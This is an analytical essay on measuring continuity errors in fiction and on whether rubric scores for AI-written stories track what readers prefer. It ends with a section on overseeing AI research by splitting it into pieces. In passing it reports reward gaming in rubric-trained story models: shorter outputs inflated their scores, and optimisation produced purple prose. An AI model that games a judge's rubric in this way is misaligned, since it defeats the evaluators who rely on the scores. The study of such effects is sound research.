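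The two runs in Wan and Chen's trial with the marker allow a rough calculation on real data. Wan and Chen checked every report by hand and found that one run had caught about 38 percent of the confirmed errors and the other about 91 percent. Every confirmed error was in at least one run, so about 29 percent were in both. The formula then gives 0.38 × 0.91 ÷ 0.29, or about 1.19 times the number found, which would mean about 19 missed errors for every 100 that the two runs caught. But the same model did both runs, so the real number is probably higher.

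False alarms make the estimate too high. If 4 of the first checker's 20 reports and 3 of the second's 15 were wrong, and none of those were on both lists, the corrected estimate would be 16 × 12 ÷ 10, or about 19 errors instead of 30. Someone therefore has to confirm the reports before calculating the estimate, and notice when two reports describe the same mistake but quote different sentences.

Very different checkers don't necessarily solve the problem. If one looks only at dates and the other only at characters, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high. A publisher would do better to choose two checkers with different weaknesses, such as a copy editor and a language model, and have both look for every kind of error. It would also help to estimate each kind separately, because two checkers who agree on nearly every wrong date may still have missed most of the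 places where a character knows a secret they shouldn't.

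## Do readers rate consistent novels higher?

Counting contradictions is useful to a publisher only if readers mind them. Someone reading for pleasure may not notice that a character's age is wrong, or may not care. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of readers a novel with its errors and another group the same novel with the errors repaired, then comparing the ratings. They have mostly relied on less direct evidence, which suggests that consistency helps a little but can't show how much.

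### Ratings of 600 published novels

Yang and Jin's benchmark, LongStoryEval, covers 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025. It includes each book's average rating on Goodreads, a website where readers review books, and 340,000 reviews in total. Language models sorted the reviewers' comments into more than a thousand topics, which Yang and Jin grouped into eight aspects: plot and structure, characters, writing, world-building, themes, emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations.

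The eight categories don't include consistency. Remarks about continuity count as plot and structure, along with those about pacing, twists and endings. Remarks about the consistency of an invented world count as world-building. Reviewers often mention plot, characters and writing style, but a comment about plot is as likely to be about a slow middle as about a wrong date.

To estimate which aspects matter most, Yang and Jin had language models score 150 of the novels on each aspect and compared each set of scores with the readers' average ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of book pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. When GPT-4o scored the books chapter by chapter, tau was 0.17 for characters, 0.14 for plot, 0.10 for writing and 0.08 for world-building.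 Yang and Jin conclude from results like these that plot and characters are the most influential of the objective aspects.

That conclusion is shaky, because a low tau can mean either that readers care little about an aspect or that the model is bad at scoring it. GPT-4o's scores for enjoyment had a tau of only 0.09, more likely because GPT-4o can't tell which novels people will enjoy than because enjoyment affects readers' ratings less than plot does. GPT-4o could also be bad at scoring world-building. With 150 books, chance typically shifts a tau by about 0.055, nearly as much as the gap between plot and world-building. Yang and Jin themselves caution that firmer conclusions need more research.

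They also tried a method that doesn't depend on a model's scores. For each aspect, they averaged the ratings from only the reviews that mention it and checked how closely that average matched the book's overall rating. Characters scored highest at 0.83, followed by plot at 0.80, and world-building was lowest at 0.66. But a reviewer who mentions the characters is still rating the whole book. An aspect that nearly every review mentions will also score high automatically, because its average includes nearly all the ratings.

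Even GPT-4o's overall scores put only about 58 percent of book pairs in the same order as readers did (a tau of 0.15). Yang and Jin trained a smaller model, NovelCritique, on 176,000 reviews of the other 450 books, and it matched readers on about 64 percent of pairs (a tau of 0.28).

When GPT-4o read a whole novel in one pass instead of scoring it chapter by chapter, tau fell to 0.055, barely better than guessing, although this test covered only the novels short enough to fit in the model's context. DeepSeek-V2.5 showed the same gap, so scoring chapter by chapter probably works better than a single reading, at least for models of that generation.

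Scores based on a condensed version of each book are more informative about continuity. With the plot cut to a summary of at most 1,000 words, GPT-4o reached a tau of 0.13, almost as good as scoring every chapter, for less than a quarter of the cost. NovelCritique, the best predictor of ratings in the study, also works from condensed material. A 1,000-word summary of *The Ferry House* would probably leave out Nora's age and the date on Thomas's letter, so NovelCritique had little chance of detecting most continuity errors. Readers might still care about these errors, since NovelCritique put about 36 percent of pairs in the wrong order and contradictions could explain some of those.

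Ratings of published novels may not show how much readers care about consistency. Yang and Jin suggest that writing quality had little influence on ratings because most of the books they studied were about equally well written. The same may be true of consistency. If copy editors have already removed the worst contradictions, the remaining differences between books could be too small to affect ratings, even if readers would hate a novel that no editor had checked.

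### Machine-written stories with fewer contradictions

Stories that language models write vary more, and researchers can generate them from the same prompt with different methods. Wan and Chen scored their stories for both consistency and writing quality. They measured quality with WritingBench, in which a language model generates five criteria for each prompt and then scores the story from 1 to 10 on each. They used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to find the contradictions.

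The table gives their results for stories of about 10,000 words. Density is the number of error subtypes per 10,000 words. StoryWriter is an earlier program that divides the writing among several copies of a model, and DOME is the program that stores facts in a graph.

| Method | Density, GPT-5.6 Luna | Quality, GPT-5.6 Luna | Density, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Quality, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
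| Whole story in one go | 5.43 | 9.23 | 6.23 | 8.71 |
| Rolling summary | 4.64 | 9.23 | 5.98 | 8.95 |
| NSTAgent | 4.85 | 9.26 | 4.54 | 9.00 |
| StoryWriter | 5.16 | 8.41 | 7.40 | 7.35 |
| DOME | 6.86 | 6.95 | 9.61 | 4.87 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, writing from a rolling summary instead of in one go reduced the density by about 15 percent and left quality at 9.23. Wan and Chen don't report whether that reduction is statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replacing the summary with NSTAgent's structured record reduced the density by a statistically significant 24 percent but raised quality by only 0.05, which could easily be chance.

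DOME did worst on both measures. Contradictions might have lowered the quality of its stories, but the programs also differ in many other ways, including how they plan a story and divide it into chapters. GPT-5.6 Luna's stories were slightly more consistent when it used StoryWriter than when it wrote them in one go, yet their quality was 0.8 points lower.

In longer stories, the two measures sometimes improved together. At 100,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's density was a third lower with NSTAgent than with a rolling summary, and its quality rose from 8.96 to 9.20, a difference too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna also gained 0.18 points of quality at that length, but at 50,000 words its quality rose by only 0.01 even though its density fell by 0.74. Quality can also improve while density worsens. As DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stories with NSTAgent grew from 10,000 to 50,000 words, their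 density rose from 4.54 to 5.79 and their quality from 9.00 to 9.24. Wan and Chen suggest that longer stories may develop richer plots.

The quality scores are a poor substitute for readers' opinions. Many are above 9 out of 10, so a better story has little room to score higher. The instructions for inventing criteria mention coherence, and one of the criteria Wan and Chen print asks about "logical consistency", so a story may gain quality points for containing fewer contradictions. Another criterion rewards a story for consisting entirely of dialogue, because the prompt asked for that. The judge also scores the complete story in a single reading, an approach that hardly predicted readers' ratings when GPT-4o was used to score published novels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much newer and may do better, but Wan and Chen did not compare its scores with people's. They say their conclusions are about the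 metrics, not readers' experience.

### What people said about machine-written fiction

Some researchers have asked people. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, collected human ratings of 500 stories, half in English and half in Chinese. Despite the title, these are not novels. The English stories average about 6,300 words. Eight raters from a university arts faculty scored them from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, with two raters for each story and no author's name shown. The averages for the English stories include these:

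| Who wrote the stories | Overall | Plot | Grammar | Fluency | Variety of language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of the O. Henry Award | 4.60 | 4.40 | 4.90 | 4.57 | 4.46 |
| Authors on a fiction website | 4.08 | 4.09 | 4.83 | 4.20 | 4.18 |
| GPT-4o, from outlines of human stories | 3.65 | 3.52 | 4.86 | 4.35 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.91 | 3.11 | 4.83 | 4.39 | 2.78 |
| LongWriter, a small model for long texts | 2.50 | 2.71 | 4.73 | 4.10 | 2.61 |

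Grammar is probably the easiest of the ten criteria to check, and it hardly distinguishes the groups. GPT-4o matched the website's writers on grammar and beat them on fluency, but its stories scored more than a point lower overall. If every story does well on a property, that property can't explain why people prefer one story to another.

Wang and colleagues did not score continuity separately. Raters could tick "continuity errors" or "unresolved subplots" as a reason for marking down the plot, and they could also name faults that weren't on the list. The plot faults they added most often were repetition (109 times), overly optimistic plotlines (102) and clichés (63). Under characters, they added flat characters 87 times and contradictory characterization, a kind of inconsistency, 52 times. A continuity checker would not report many of these faults. The counts leave out the faults raters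 could tick, so they don't show whether repetition was more common than continuity errors.

The prizewinners' high scores should be read with some caution. If a rater gave an award-winning story less than 3 overall, Wang and colleagues rejected the rater's work and had someone annotate the story again. This removed low scores for the prize stories, which explains part of the gap between them and the language models' stories.

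Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models could reproduce the human ratings of plot, characters and setting. The models scored stories either after ticking faults and merits from the list the raters used, or without the list. The four best models agreed with people more closely without it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation on English stories was 0.31 with the list and 0.45 without it. One explanation is that the list left out too many of the faults that mattered. When Wang and colleagues added the most common missing faults, such as repetition, agreement improved for stories written entirely by models but fell for stories written by people, so a list that suits one kind of fiction may be misleading for another.

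*AutoFiction* is a platform that publishes whole AI-written novels, 41 so far, and collects readers' reviews, comments on chapters and paragraphs, and reading times. According to the researchers' summary of early feedback, readers found interesting descriptions and ideas, but the novels often lacked long-range coherence and good prose, with repeated concepts, distracting details and weak dialogue.

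The readers had these complaints even though Autofiction, the software that writes the books, reviews each full draft and audits it across chapters before revising it. Either the audits missed many problems, or readers use "incoherent" to mean more than the contradictions an audit checks for, such as events that have no consequences. The feedback is still the best sign here that readers of machine-written novels care about coherence. But the same books also had poor dialogue and repetition, so we can't tell how much each fault lowered readers' opinions.

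Developers of writing software have noticed the same mix of problems. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), which presents a model trained to write books, says that a model can keep a long story coherent while its prose still feels synthetic, and uses this to argue for training on human-written books.

Many comparisons between human and machine writing can't help answer this question. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had readers compare human and AI writing blind, but the excerpts were at most 450 words long. Readers can judge style at that length, but there is almost no room for the kind of contradiction that can occur between chapters 4 and 20 of a novel.

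### Do readers notice, and does it spoil the book?

The vegetarian Mary, whom de Langis and colleagues used to test language models, comes from a psychology experiment on how people read contradictions, described in *Updating a mental model* (1993). Albrecht and O'Brien timed people as they read short passages one line at a time. Some read that Mary was a strict vegetarian, and others that she loved junk food. After several lines about something else, she ordered a cheeseburger. People took longer to read that line if they had read that Mary was a vegetarian, even though it fitted with the lines just before it.

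Readers can slow down without having spotted a mistake. In *Updating a situation model* (1998), O'Brien and colleagues added a version explaining that Mary was no longer a vegetarian. The cheeseburger was then consistent with the story, but readers still slowed down a little. The old fact seems to come to mind and interfere even after the story has replaced it.

These passages were also far shorter than a novel. Albrecht and O'Brien's readers had to remember Mary's diet for a few lines, while a reader of *The Ferry House* has to remember Nora's birthday for eleven chapters, possibly over several weeks. The English students missed more than a third of the flawed stories in FlawedFictions, even though the stories were short and the students were looking for errors. Someone reading a whole novel for pleasure probably notices a much smaller share of its errors.

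An error's effect on ratings depends on whether it spoils the book for readers who notice it. Green and Brock studied a closely related question in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), where "transportation" means being absorbed in a story. They asked people to read a story, report how absorbed they had been, and circle anything in the text that seemed false. The more absorbed readers circled fewer passages.

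This could mean that false notes break a reader's absorption, or that an absorbed reader overlooks false notes. Busselle and Bilandzic argue for the first explanation in *Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories* (2008). They say people don't normally ask whether a story is plausible, but noticing an inconsistency interrupts their involvement and makes them start judging the story. Both explanations could be true, in which case the same error would do more harm in a dull novel than in a gripping one. Green and Brock's experiment can't settle this, because they didn't plant the false notes and people disagreed about where the false notes were.

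### Admired novels that contain errors

Some of the most admired novels contain well-known continuity errors. In the first edition of *Don Quixote* (1605), Sancho Panza's donkey disappears and later returns, both times without explanation. Cervantes or his printer tried to fix this in the second edition by adding passages in which a thief steals the donkey and Sancho gets it back. But the theft comes too early, so Sancho is riding the donkey again shortly after losing it. In the second part of the novel (1615), Cervantes jokes about the error by having Sancho blame it on the historian or the printer. In a poll that the Norwegian Book Clubs published in 2002, about a hundred well-known writers still voted *Don Quixote* the best work of fiction ever written.

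In *Madame Bovary* (1856), Flaubert describes Emma's eyes as brown, black and blue in different places. This may not be an error. He writes that her brown eyes look black because of her lashes, and elsewhere that they are black in shadow and dark blue in daylight. ConStory-Checker would probably still report an appearance mismatch. The critic Enid Starkie treated the differences as carelessness. The narrator of Julian Barnes's novel *Flaubert's Parrot* (1984) is furious with Starkie for this, but admits that he had never noticed the colors himself, however often he had read the book.

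These examples prove little more than that a novel can survive continuity errors. Nobody remembers the novels that failed partly because readers kept noticing contradictions. Scholars have spent centuries looking for mistakes in *Don Quixote*, so its errors are well known mainly because the book is famous. Both slips are also harmless in Ryan's sense, since neither plot depends on the donkey's theft or the color of Emma's eyes. A great detective novel in which the murderer could not have committed the murder would be much more informative.

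### The missing experiment

None of these studies planted errors in a complete novel, or repaired the ones already there, and then measured what readers thought of it. A good experiment would use an unpublished novel and randomly assign each reader one version. *The Ferry House* could have three versions: one with no errors, one with only the wrong age, and one with only the scene in which Edwin consoles Nora too early. Comparing their ratings would show whether readers rate a novel lower for a harmless slip, and how much more a slip that ruins the ending lowers the rating. Readers should rate the novel before anyone asks whether they noticed a mistake, because the question would prompt them to look for one.

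Testing whether readers rate a more consistent version of a novel higher is difficult because it requires so much reading. Suppose ratings of the same novel typically vary by about one star from reader to reader. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a star between two versions, researchers would need about 390 readers for each. If the novel takes eight hours to read, the comparison would require roughly 6,300 hours of reading. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a star would take four times as many readers.

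Short stories would be much cheaper to test. Ahuja and colleagues have 207 stories in both an original and a flawed version, but they asked people to find the errors, not to say how much they liked the stories. Researchers could ask new readers to rate both versions, as long as a model had also rewritten the ones without errors, so that readers weren't just reacting to machine-written prose. Even then, a single error is more prominent in a short story than in a novel, and readers meet both halves of the contradiction within a few minutes. If they didn't mind the errors in short stories, they probably wouldn't mind a character's wrong age in chapter 12 of a novel, but if they did, researchers would still need to test novels separately.

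## Why can a story pass every check and still be poor?

A story can avoid contradicting itself by establishing very little. "It rained. A woman waited for the ferry. Nobody came." contains no continuity errors, but few editors would buy it. Deleting statements from a logically consistent set always leaves a consistent set, so an author can usually avoid contradictions by cutting. Cutting an explanation can create one, though, as in the summary where a dragon gave chase while asleep, because readers assume that nothing has changed unless they read otherwise. An author who adds detail, such as giving Nora a birthday, a brother in Lisbon and a locked study, has far more chances to make a continuity error.

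Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *POLARIS* when they trained a small language model to write stories and rewarded it with scores from a rubric. Shorter stories could earn inflated scores because they gave the judge fewer sentences to penalize. The researchers then scaled the reward with length, so that a story a quarter as long as requested kept only half its reward.

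A checker can also require a story to contain certain things, but an author can meet those requirements in a dull way. *QUIET* (Zou and Xu, 2026) used a mystery story with 36 blanks and 20 conditions on how to fill them. For example, the narrator's brain must have an abnormality that causes him pain and is connected to a job ordinary people can't do. Of the 135 literary enthusiasts who tried it, 100 gave up partway, some complaining that their earlier answers had blocked later ones. Another 31 met every condition with obvious answers, such as amnesia for the abnormality and detective for the job. The other four made the shortlist. Nobody scored the answers systematically, so the division between the 31 and the four rests on the organizers' taste.

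### Three ways to combine the parts

Whether a dull but consistent story gets a low total depends on how the judge combines the scores. In an invented short story, "The Inventory", Mrs Crane lists every object in a locked study, and all the details agree. In another, "The Confession", Nora tells Edwin how her father died. The scene is gripping, but Nora's age changes halfway through and a letter has two different dates. Suppose a judge scores each story from 0 to 1 on consistency (*C*) and on how much it engages readers (*E*). "The Inventory" gets 1.0 and 0.2, and "The Confession" gets 0.6 and 0.9.

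The judge could combine the two scores in at least three ways:

- **Weighted sum:** *Q* = *wC* + (1 − *w*)*E*, where *w* is the weight on consistency.
- **Gate:** *Q* = *E* if *C* is at least some threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise.
- **Interaction:** *Q* = *C* × *E*, so the value of each property depends on the other.

| Rule | "The Inventory" | "The Confession" |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
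| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Gate, *t* = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Gate, *t* = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Only the weighted sum lets consistency make up for dullness, and "The Inventory" wins if consistency has enough weight. A gate gives no credit for consistency, but a strict one rejects "The Confession" over two mistakes that a copy editor could fix in a minute.

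The rules also assign different values to those fixes. Raising the consistency of "The Confession" from 0.6 to 1.0 adds 0.20 under the equally weighted sum and 0.36 under the interaction. The same improvement to a story as dull as "The Inventory" adds 0.20 under the sum but only 0.08 under the interaction. However, absorbed readers may overlook mistakes. If they do, a slip hurts a dull story more than a gripping one, and multiplying the scores would be the wrong kind of interaction.

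Human ratings collected by Wang and colleagues show how easily points for grammar and fluency can inflate a story's total score. For GPT-4o's English stories, the scores for plot, grammar, fluency and variety of language average 3.78 out of 5, but the raters gave those stories only 2.91 overall. Without grammar and fluency, the average falls to 2.95. For the prizewinning stories, leaving out those two criteria only lowers the average from 4.58 to 4.43, against an overall rating of 4.60. The raters scored other criteria too, so these averages don't show how they decided on the overall ratings. But a rubric that gives a quarter of its points for grammar will clearly overrate a writer whose main strength is grammar.

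### Can a list of features settle an aesthetic question?

All three rules need a score for engagement, but the British philosopher Frank Sibley gave a reason to doubt that checkable features could supply one in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959). He observed that anyone with normal senses and intelligence can tell that a novel has many characters and deals with life in a manufacturing town. A reader needs a further ability, which he called taste or perceptiveness, to notice that the characters never come alive or that an episode strikes a false note.

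Sibley accepted that a work's aesthetic qualities depend on its ordinary features, so that changing one word can spoil a line. But he denied that any list of ordinary features logically guarantees an aesthetic quality, in the way that four equal sides and four right angles guarantee that a figure is a square. "Intelligent" has no such strict definition, but if someone learns quickly, reasons well and grasps difficult ideas, at some point we have to admit that she is intelligent. Sibley thought that no list of features could force us in this way to call something "delicate". Pale colors and slender lines count toward delicacy, yet an object with every such feature may be insipid instead.

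He did allow that ordinary features can rule a quality out. For example, a picture painted entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. Continuity checks also seem better suited to ruling qualities out than to establishing them. Finding a contradiction at the climax can show that a plot isn't tightly constructed, but a plot isn't shown to be gripping by having dates that match, however many there are.

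Sibley's argument covers only logical guarantees, and a criterion can predict readers' ratings without guaranteeing anything. The paper is also mainly about qualities such as delicacy, not whether a work is good overall.

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley did offer general reasons for that verdict. In *Aesthetics* (1958), he proposed that unity, complexity and intensity always count in a work's favor. Other philosophers objected that a merit in one work can be a defect in another. In "On the Generality of Critical Reasons" (1962), Beardsley replied with the example of humor in tragedy. The drunken porter in *Macbeth* heightens the tension, while a joke in another play might reduce it. Humor is therefore a merit only in some plays, but this explanation assumes that dramatic tension is a merit in plays generally.

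Sibley and Beardsley can both be right, because Sibley's argument concerns the step from ordinary features to qualities such as unity, while Beardsley reasoned from those qualities to a verdict. Sibley included "unified" among the words that require taste, and a continuity checker provides evidence about only one part of unity. "The Inventory" may well be unified, but it is neither complex nor intense. An author who cuts detail to avoid contradictions may be giving up complexity for unity.

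### When adding up beats the expert

Psychologists have strong evidence that adding up separate scores often predicts better than an expert's overall impression. Robyn Dawes reviewed this evidence in "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979). An "improper" model uses weights that weren't chosen to fit the data best, such as equal weights for all the criteria.

One of Dawes's examples was admission to graduate study in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings faculty gave the same students years later. An equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.48. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because it includes only admitted students, whose committee ratings varied less than those of all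 applicants. But sums also beat experts in his other examples, including one in which clinicians tried to distinguish neurotic from psychotic patients.

A sum treats identical cases identically. Experts don't always do so, and neither do language models. The model that stood in for an expert in Ye and Benton's experiments gave the same story marks that varied by several points. Dawes still thought experts were essential for choosing the criteria and often for scoring them, but bad at combining the scores in their heads.

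His argument works best when a higher score on any criterion makes the story better, whatever its other scores are. "Contains humor" fails that condition in Beardsley's example, but "sustains tension" may meet it. A sensible rubric for fiction would therefore score qualities that are nearly always merits and let the judge decide whether a particular joke contributes to them.

The argument also needs an outcome separate from the expert's verdict. In the Oregon case, that outcome was later faculty ratings. If the outcome for a novel is whether the editor likes it, the editor's overall judgment wins by definition. A fair test could have editors score manuscripts both overall and on separate criteria, then publish all of them. It could then compare how well the overall scores and the summed criterion scores predict readers' average ratings. The test could instead use sales, or whether people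 still read the book in twenty years, but the choice of outcome might change which method predicts better. Spangher and colleagues found that stated criteria predicted which stories appeared on best-of lists as well as the model they trained directly on texts and verdicts did, but were much worse than that model at predicting readers' votes.

Nobody seems to have run this test on novels. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' study, in which a list of faults made the best language models agree less with human raters. But those models weren't adding up scores, so this is only weak evidence against Dawes.

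### Do rubrics fail because they ignore interactions?

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that rubrics fail because adding up separate scores for character, plot, tone and theme treats them as independent and discards the interactions between them. A character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot, the plot limits the tone, and the tone affects the theme.

This confuses independence with additivity. If plot and character were independent, knowing a story's score for one would not help predict its score for the other. If they were additive, improving the plot would raise the total by the same amount whatever the characters were like. A weighted sum assumes only additivity. Test scores and college grades tend to rise together, for instance, and Dawes's sums worked well with both. To show that rubrics fail because they omit interactions, Zou and Xu would need to show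 that a formula with interactions predicts people's judgments better than a sum of the same scores.

One group of researchers asked annotators to score creative decisions on a tree of six dimensions with further subdivisions. They report that the scheme failed because annotators who felt that a paragraph didn't work as a whole couldn't attribute the problem to any one branch, but they give no data from that attempt. They later trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 100 explanations of creative judgments, drawn from conversations with experts, and tested it on 20 pairs of literary choices. The model's preference for the better choice grew (*p* = 0.041), but the researchers picked that version from seven they tested, partly because of its *p*-value, and they trained no model on rubric scores for comparison. The experiment suggests that expert explanations may help, but it doesn't show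 what is wrong with rubrics.

Zou and Xu put an interaction into the scoring formula for their mystery story with blanks. For each group of blanks, language models judge how well the answers satisfy the conditions, and a program measures how far the answers are from those of other models, which counts as surprise:

score = satisfaction × (1 + surprise)

Surprising answers that break the conditions therefore score zero. Zou and Xu published average satisfaction and surprise scores for twelve language models, so their formula can be compared with a weighted sum. Weighting satisfaction at 0.7 and surprise at 0.3 produces almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. The only notable change is that the models in second and fourth place, which originally scored 8.44 and 8.38 out of 14, swap positions. Equal weights give a correlation of about 0.87, and GPT-3.5-turbo comes last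 under every version.

I chose the 0.7 and 0.3 weights to approximate the formula, so the close match is no surprise.

A product behaves much like a sum when the scores fall in a narrow range, and average satisfaction ran only from 0.54 to 0.76. The interaction would matter more for answers that ignored the conditions. The formula also drops most interactions, because it averages the conditions within each group of blanks and then adds up the seven groups. People didn't score the models' answers, so the data can't show whether the product or the sum is closer to human judgment. The three language models that judged the conditions also agreed poorly with one another (an agreement score of 0.27, where 1 is perfect).

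Spangher and colleagues tested this more directly against real verdicts and found that formulas allowing interactions between the stated criteria predicted those verdicts no better than simpler formulas. Interactions may still matter for qualities missing from the list. But the evidence so far suggests that rubrics fail more from omitting qualities or scoring them badly than from adding up the scores.

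### What happens when a model writes to the criteria?

An incomplete rubric can rank existing stories well enough and still be a poor target for a writer. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Suppose a rubric rewards dialogue and plot twists but not subtext. Among stories by writers who have never seen the rubric, those with good dialogue may also tend to have good subtext. But a writer paid according to the rubric's scores has a reason to replace a meaningful silence with another twist.

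Spangher and colleagues compared how well two models judge fiction. Their full model learned directly from stories and votes, while their criteria model was limited to programs and written criteria. Each model picked one story from a group that people had written for the same prompt. The full model picked a reader favorite about 6 percentage points more often than the criteria model did (95 percent interval, 1 to 11 points). When the two disagreed, the readers' favorite was the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's.

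The researchers then had language models write 18 responses to each prompt, added the human responses, and had both judges rank them all. The full model's top-ranked response averaged the 70th percentile in the criteria model's ranking, but the criteria model's top-ranked response averaged only the 60th percentile in the full model's. A random pick would average about the 50th. Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by written criteria loses preferences nobody has written down, while selecting by the full model preserves more of what the criteria measure.

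For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice. It was half dialogue and had full marks for escalation and payoff, but zero for voice. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account with no dialogue, which had full marks for voice and zero for escalation and payoff. Each model ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

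This is only suggestive evidence of a Goodhart effect, because no people rated the generated stories and the researchers didn't train a writer on either judge's scores. They attribute the asymmetry to the full model having access to the written criteria, while the criteria model has no access to what the full model has learned. That can't be the whole explanation. If the two sets of scores followed a joint bell curve, both percentiles would be the same, because a correlation is equally strong in both directions. Perhaps many stories were nearly tied at the top on the written criteria, which would make the criteria model's highest-scoring story a rather arbitrary choice.

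Rajendhran and colleagues did train a writer on a rubric. Their model, POLARIS-9B, started from the open model Qwen3.5-9B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored its stories during training. The main part of the score was

*S* = *P* − *N* + *B* − *D*

*P* gives up to 100 points for six merits, including pacing, character depth and voice. *N* subtracts up to 151 points for ten faults, one of which covers incoherence and inconsistent point of view. *B* and *D* allow up to 8 points each for merits and faults that aren't on the list. The reward also included a gate that removed all quality credit from severely malformed outputs.

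Models that optimized for the merits began to write purple prose, so the researchers added "overwrought language" to the list of faults. The finished model, POLARIS-9B, scored 52.1 on average, up from 18.5 before training. Most of the gain came from the rubric. The model also learned from a human-written story for each prompt, but a version trained without those stories still reached 49.7.

Two annotators compared outputs on a sample of 60 that included some nonfiction, without knowing which model had written them. POLARIS-9B won 67.5 percent of its comparisons with the original model, counting ties as half a win. Against the larger Qwen3.5-27B it won 51.2 percent, effectively a tie, although it had scored more than nine points higher on the rubric with a different set of prompts. The annotators praised POLARIS-9B's voice but repeatedly complained of heavy language and contradictory details,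 faults that remained after training even though the rubric penalized them.

Training on a rubric therefore made the stories better by human standards, at least for a weak starting model. It is less clear whether more training would keep helping. GPT-5.4's stories scored 72.4 on the rubric and published human stories scored 68.7, but GPT-5.4 was also the judge. If readers prefer the human stories, training for a higher score could make a model's fiction worse.

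### Rewarding a model for predicting human writing

Developers can avoid choosing criteria by training a model to reproduce what human authors wrote. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, from the company Pageshift Entertainment, describes a model trained on about 6,000 public-domain books. Other language models first summarized each book's scenes, its chapters and the whole book. The new model then learned to reverse the process by turning a short request into a plan and the plan into the author's original text.

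Its developers started from a model without the usual training as an assistant, because that training encourages honesty and directness, while a novelist needs characters who lie and narrators who withhold information. They report that their model writes better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but list consistency over long texts as an unsolved problem. The claim about quality comes from the company that built the model, so independent readers need to confirm it. If they do, the model would be an example of prose improving without continuity being fixed.

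Imitation can fail badly with less training text. When Rajendhran and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to copy about 1,400 human stories directly, the model's rubric score fell from 18.5 to −60.6, and its stories became far too long.

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used human writing as a reward instead of a text to copy. Their model reads a summary of a novel so far, notes on its characters, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one. It then writes a detailed plan for that next chapter. The reward depends on whether the plan makes the chapter that the author actually wrote easier to predict:

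*I* = (1 − perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it) × 100

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A plan is rewarded for lowering it, so no judge has to decide whether the plan is good. If a plan reduces perplexity from 20 to 19.6, the percentage improvement, *I*, is 2 and the plan earns the full reward. If *I* is less than 0.05, the plan earns nothing.

In one small study, planning chapters with a trained model seemed to improve mainly qualities that a continuity checker doesn't measure. Gurung and Lapata trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plan chapters, using 22 recent novels, and tested it on four others. People who worked in creative writing compared the resulting chapters, with about 20 comparisons for each pair of methods. The estimated chance that a reader would prefer a chapter written with the trained model's plan to one written without a plan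 was 76.5 percent overall. It was 81 percent for creativity and 80 percent for language, but only 53 percent for plot and 47 percent for characters. With so few comparisons, any of these figures could easily be off by 20 points.

The reward was only a rough guide to people's preferences, which had a correlation of 0.33 with the improvement in prediction. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the author's real chapter to anything the models wrote. The reward also favors one ending over others that might be just as good. If the real chapter 30 of *The Ferry House* has Nora confess to Edwin at the window, a plan in which she leaves him a letter may get no reward, however moving the letter is. The calculation also requires a chapter that a person has already written, so although it is usable for training a writing model, it can't be used to judge a new manuscript.

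## What does this imply for overseeing research in parts?

An editor who distrusts a rubric's score for a novel can read the novel. People who supervise AI systems that do research may not have that option, because the systems can write more papers than anyone has time to read, some on subjects the supervisors don't know well. One proposal is for people to judge small pieces of the work and combine their judgments. The research group Ought tested this idea, and its primer *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking a sophisticated task into many small, mostly independent ones. People can then supervise each step of the reasoning directly, instead of scoring only the final result.

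The proposal works only if someone can judge a piece without seeing the rest. A reader can't check Nora's age in *The Ferry House* for consistency that way, and the same problem can arise with a research paper.

### From movie reviews to whole books

Ought (2020) tried the idea on short arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid. When the researchers did not split the arguments, they could tell true claims from false ones no better than by guessing. They did better when they split the arguments into one or two levels of steps. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method fragile even for arguments of one to five steps.

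Most research papers depend on many more steps. Suppose a paper has 20 sound steps, and a checker has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each one, independently of the others. The checker will reject at least one step in about 64 percent of such papers (1 − 0.95²⁰), and someone then has to decide whether the objection is valid.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tested decomposition on a much larger scale. OpenAI built its book-summarizing model from GPT-3, which could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged over 100,000 words. Each round of summarizing cut the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length, and each text in the next round consisted of about a dozen summaries joined together.

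At every level, people compared two summaries of the same text and chose the better one. They judged the summaries only against that text, even when it was itself a series of summaries, so they could help train the model to summarize a novel they had never read. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

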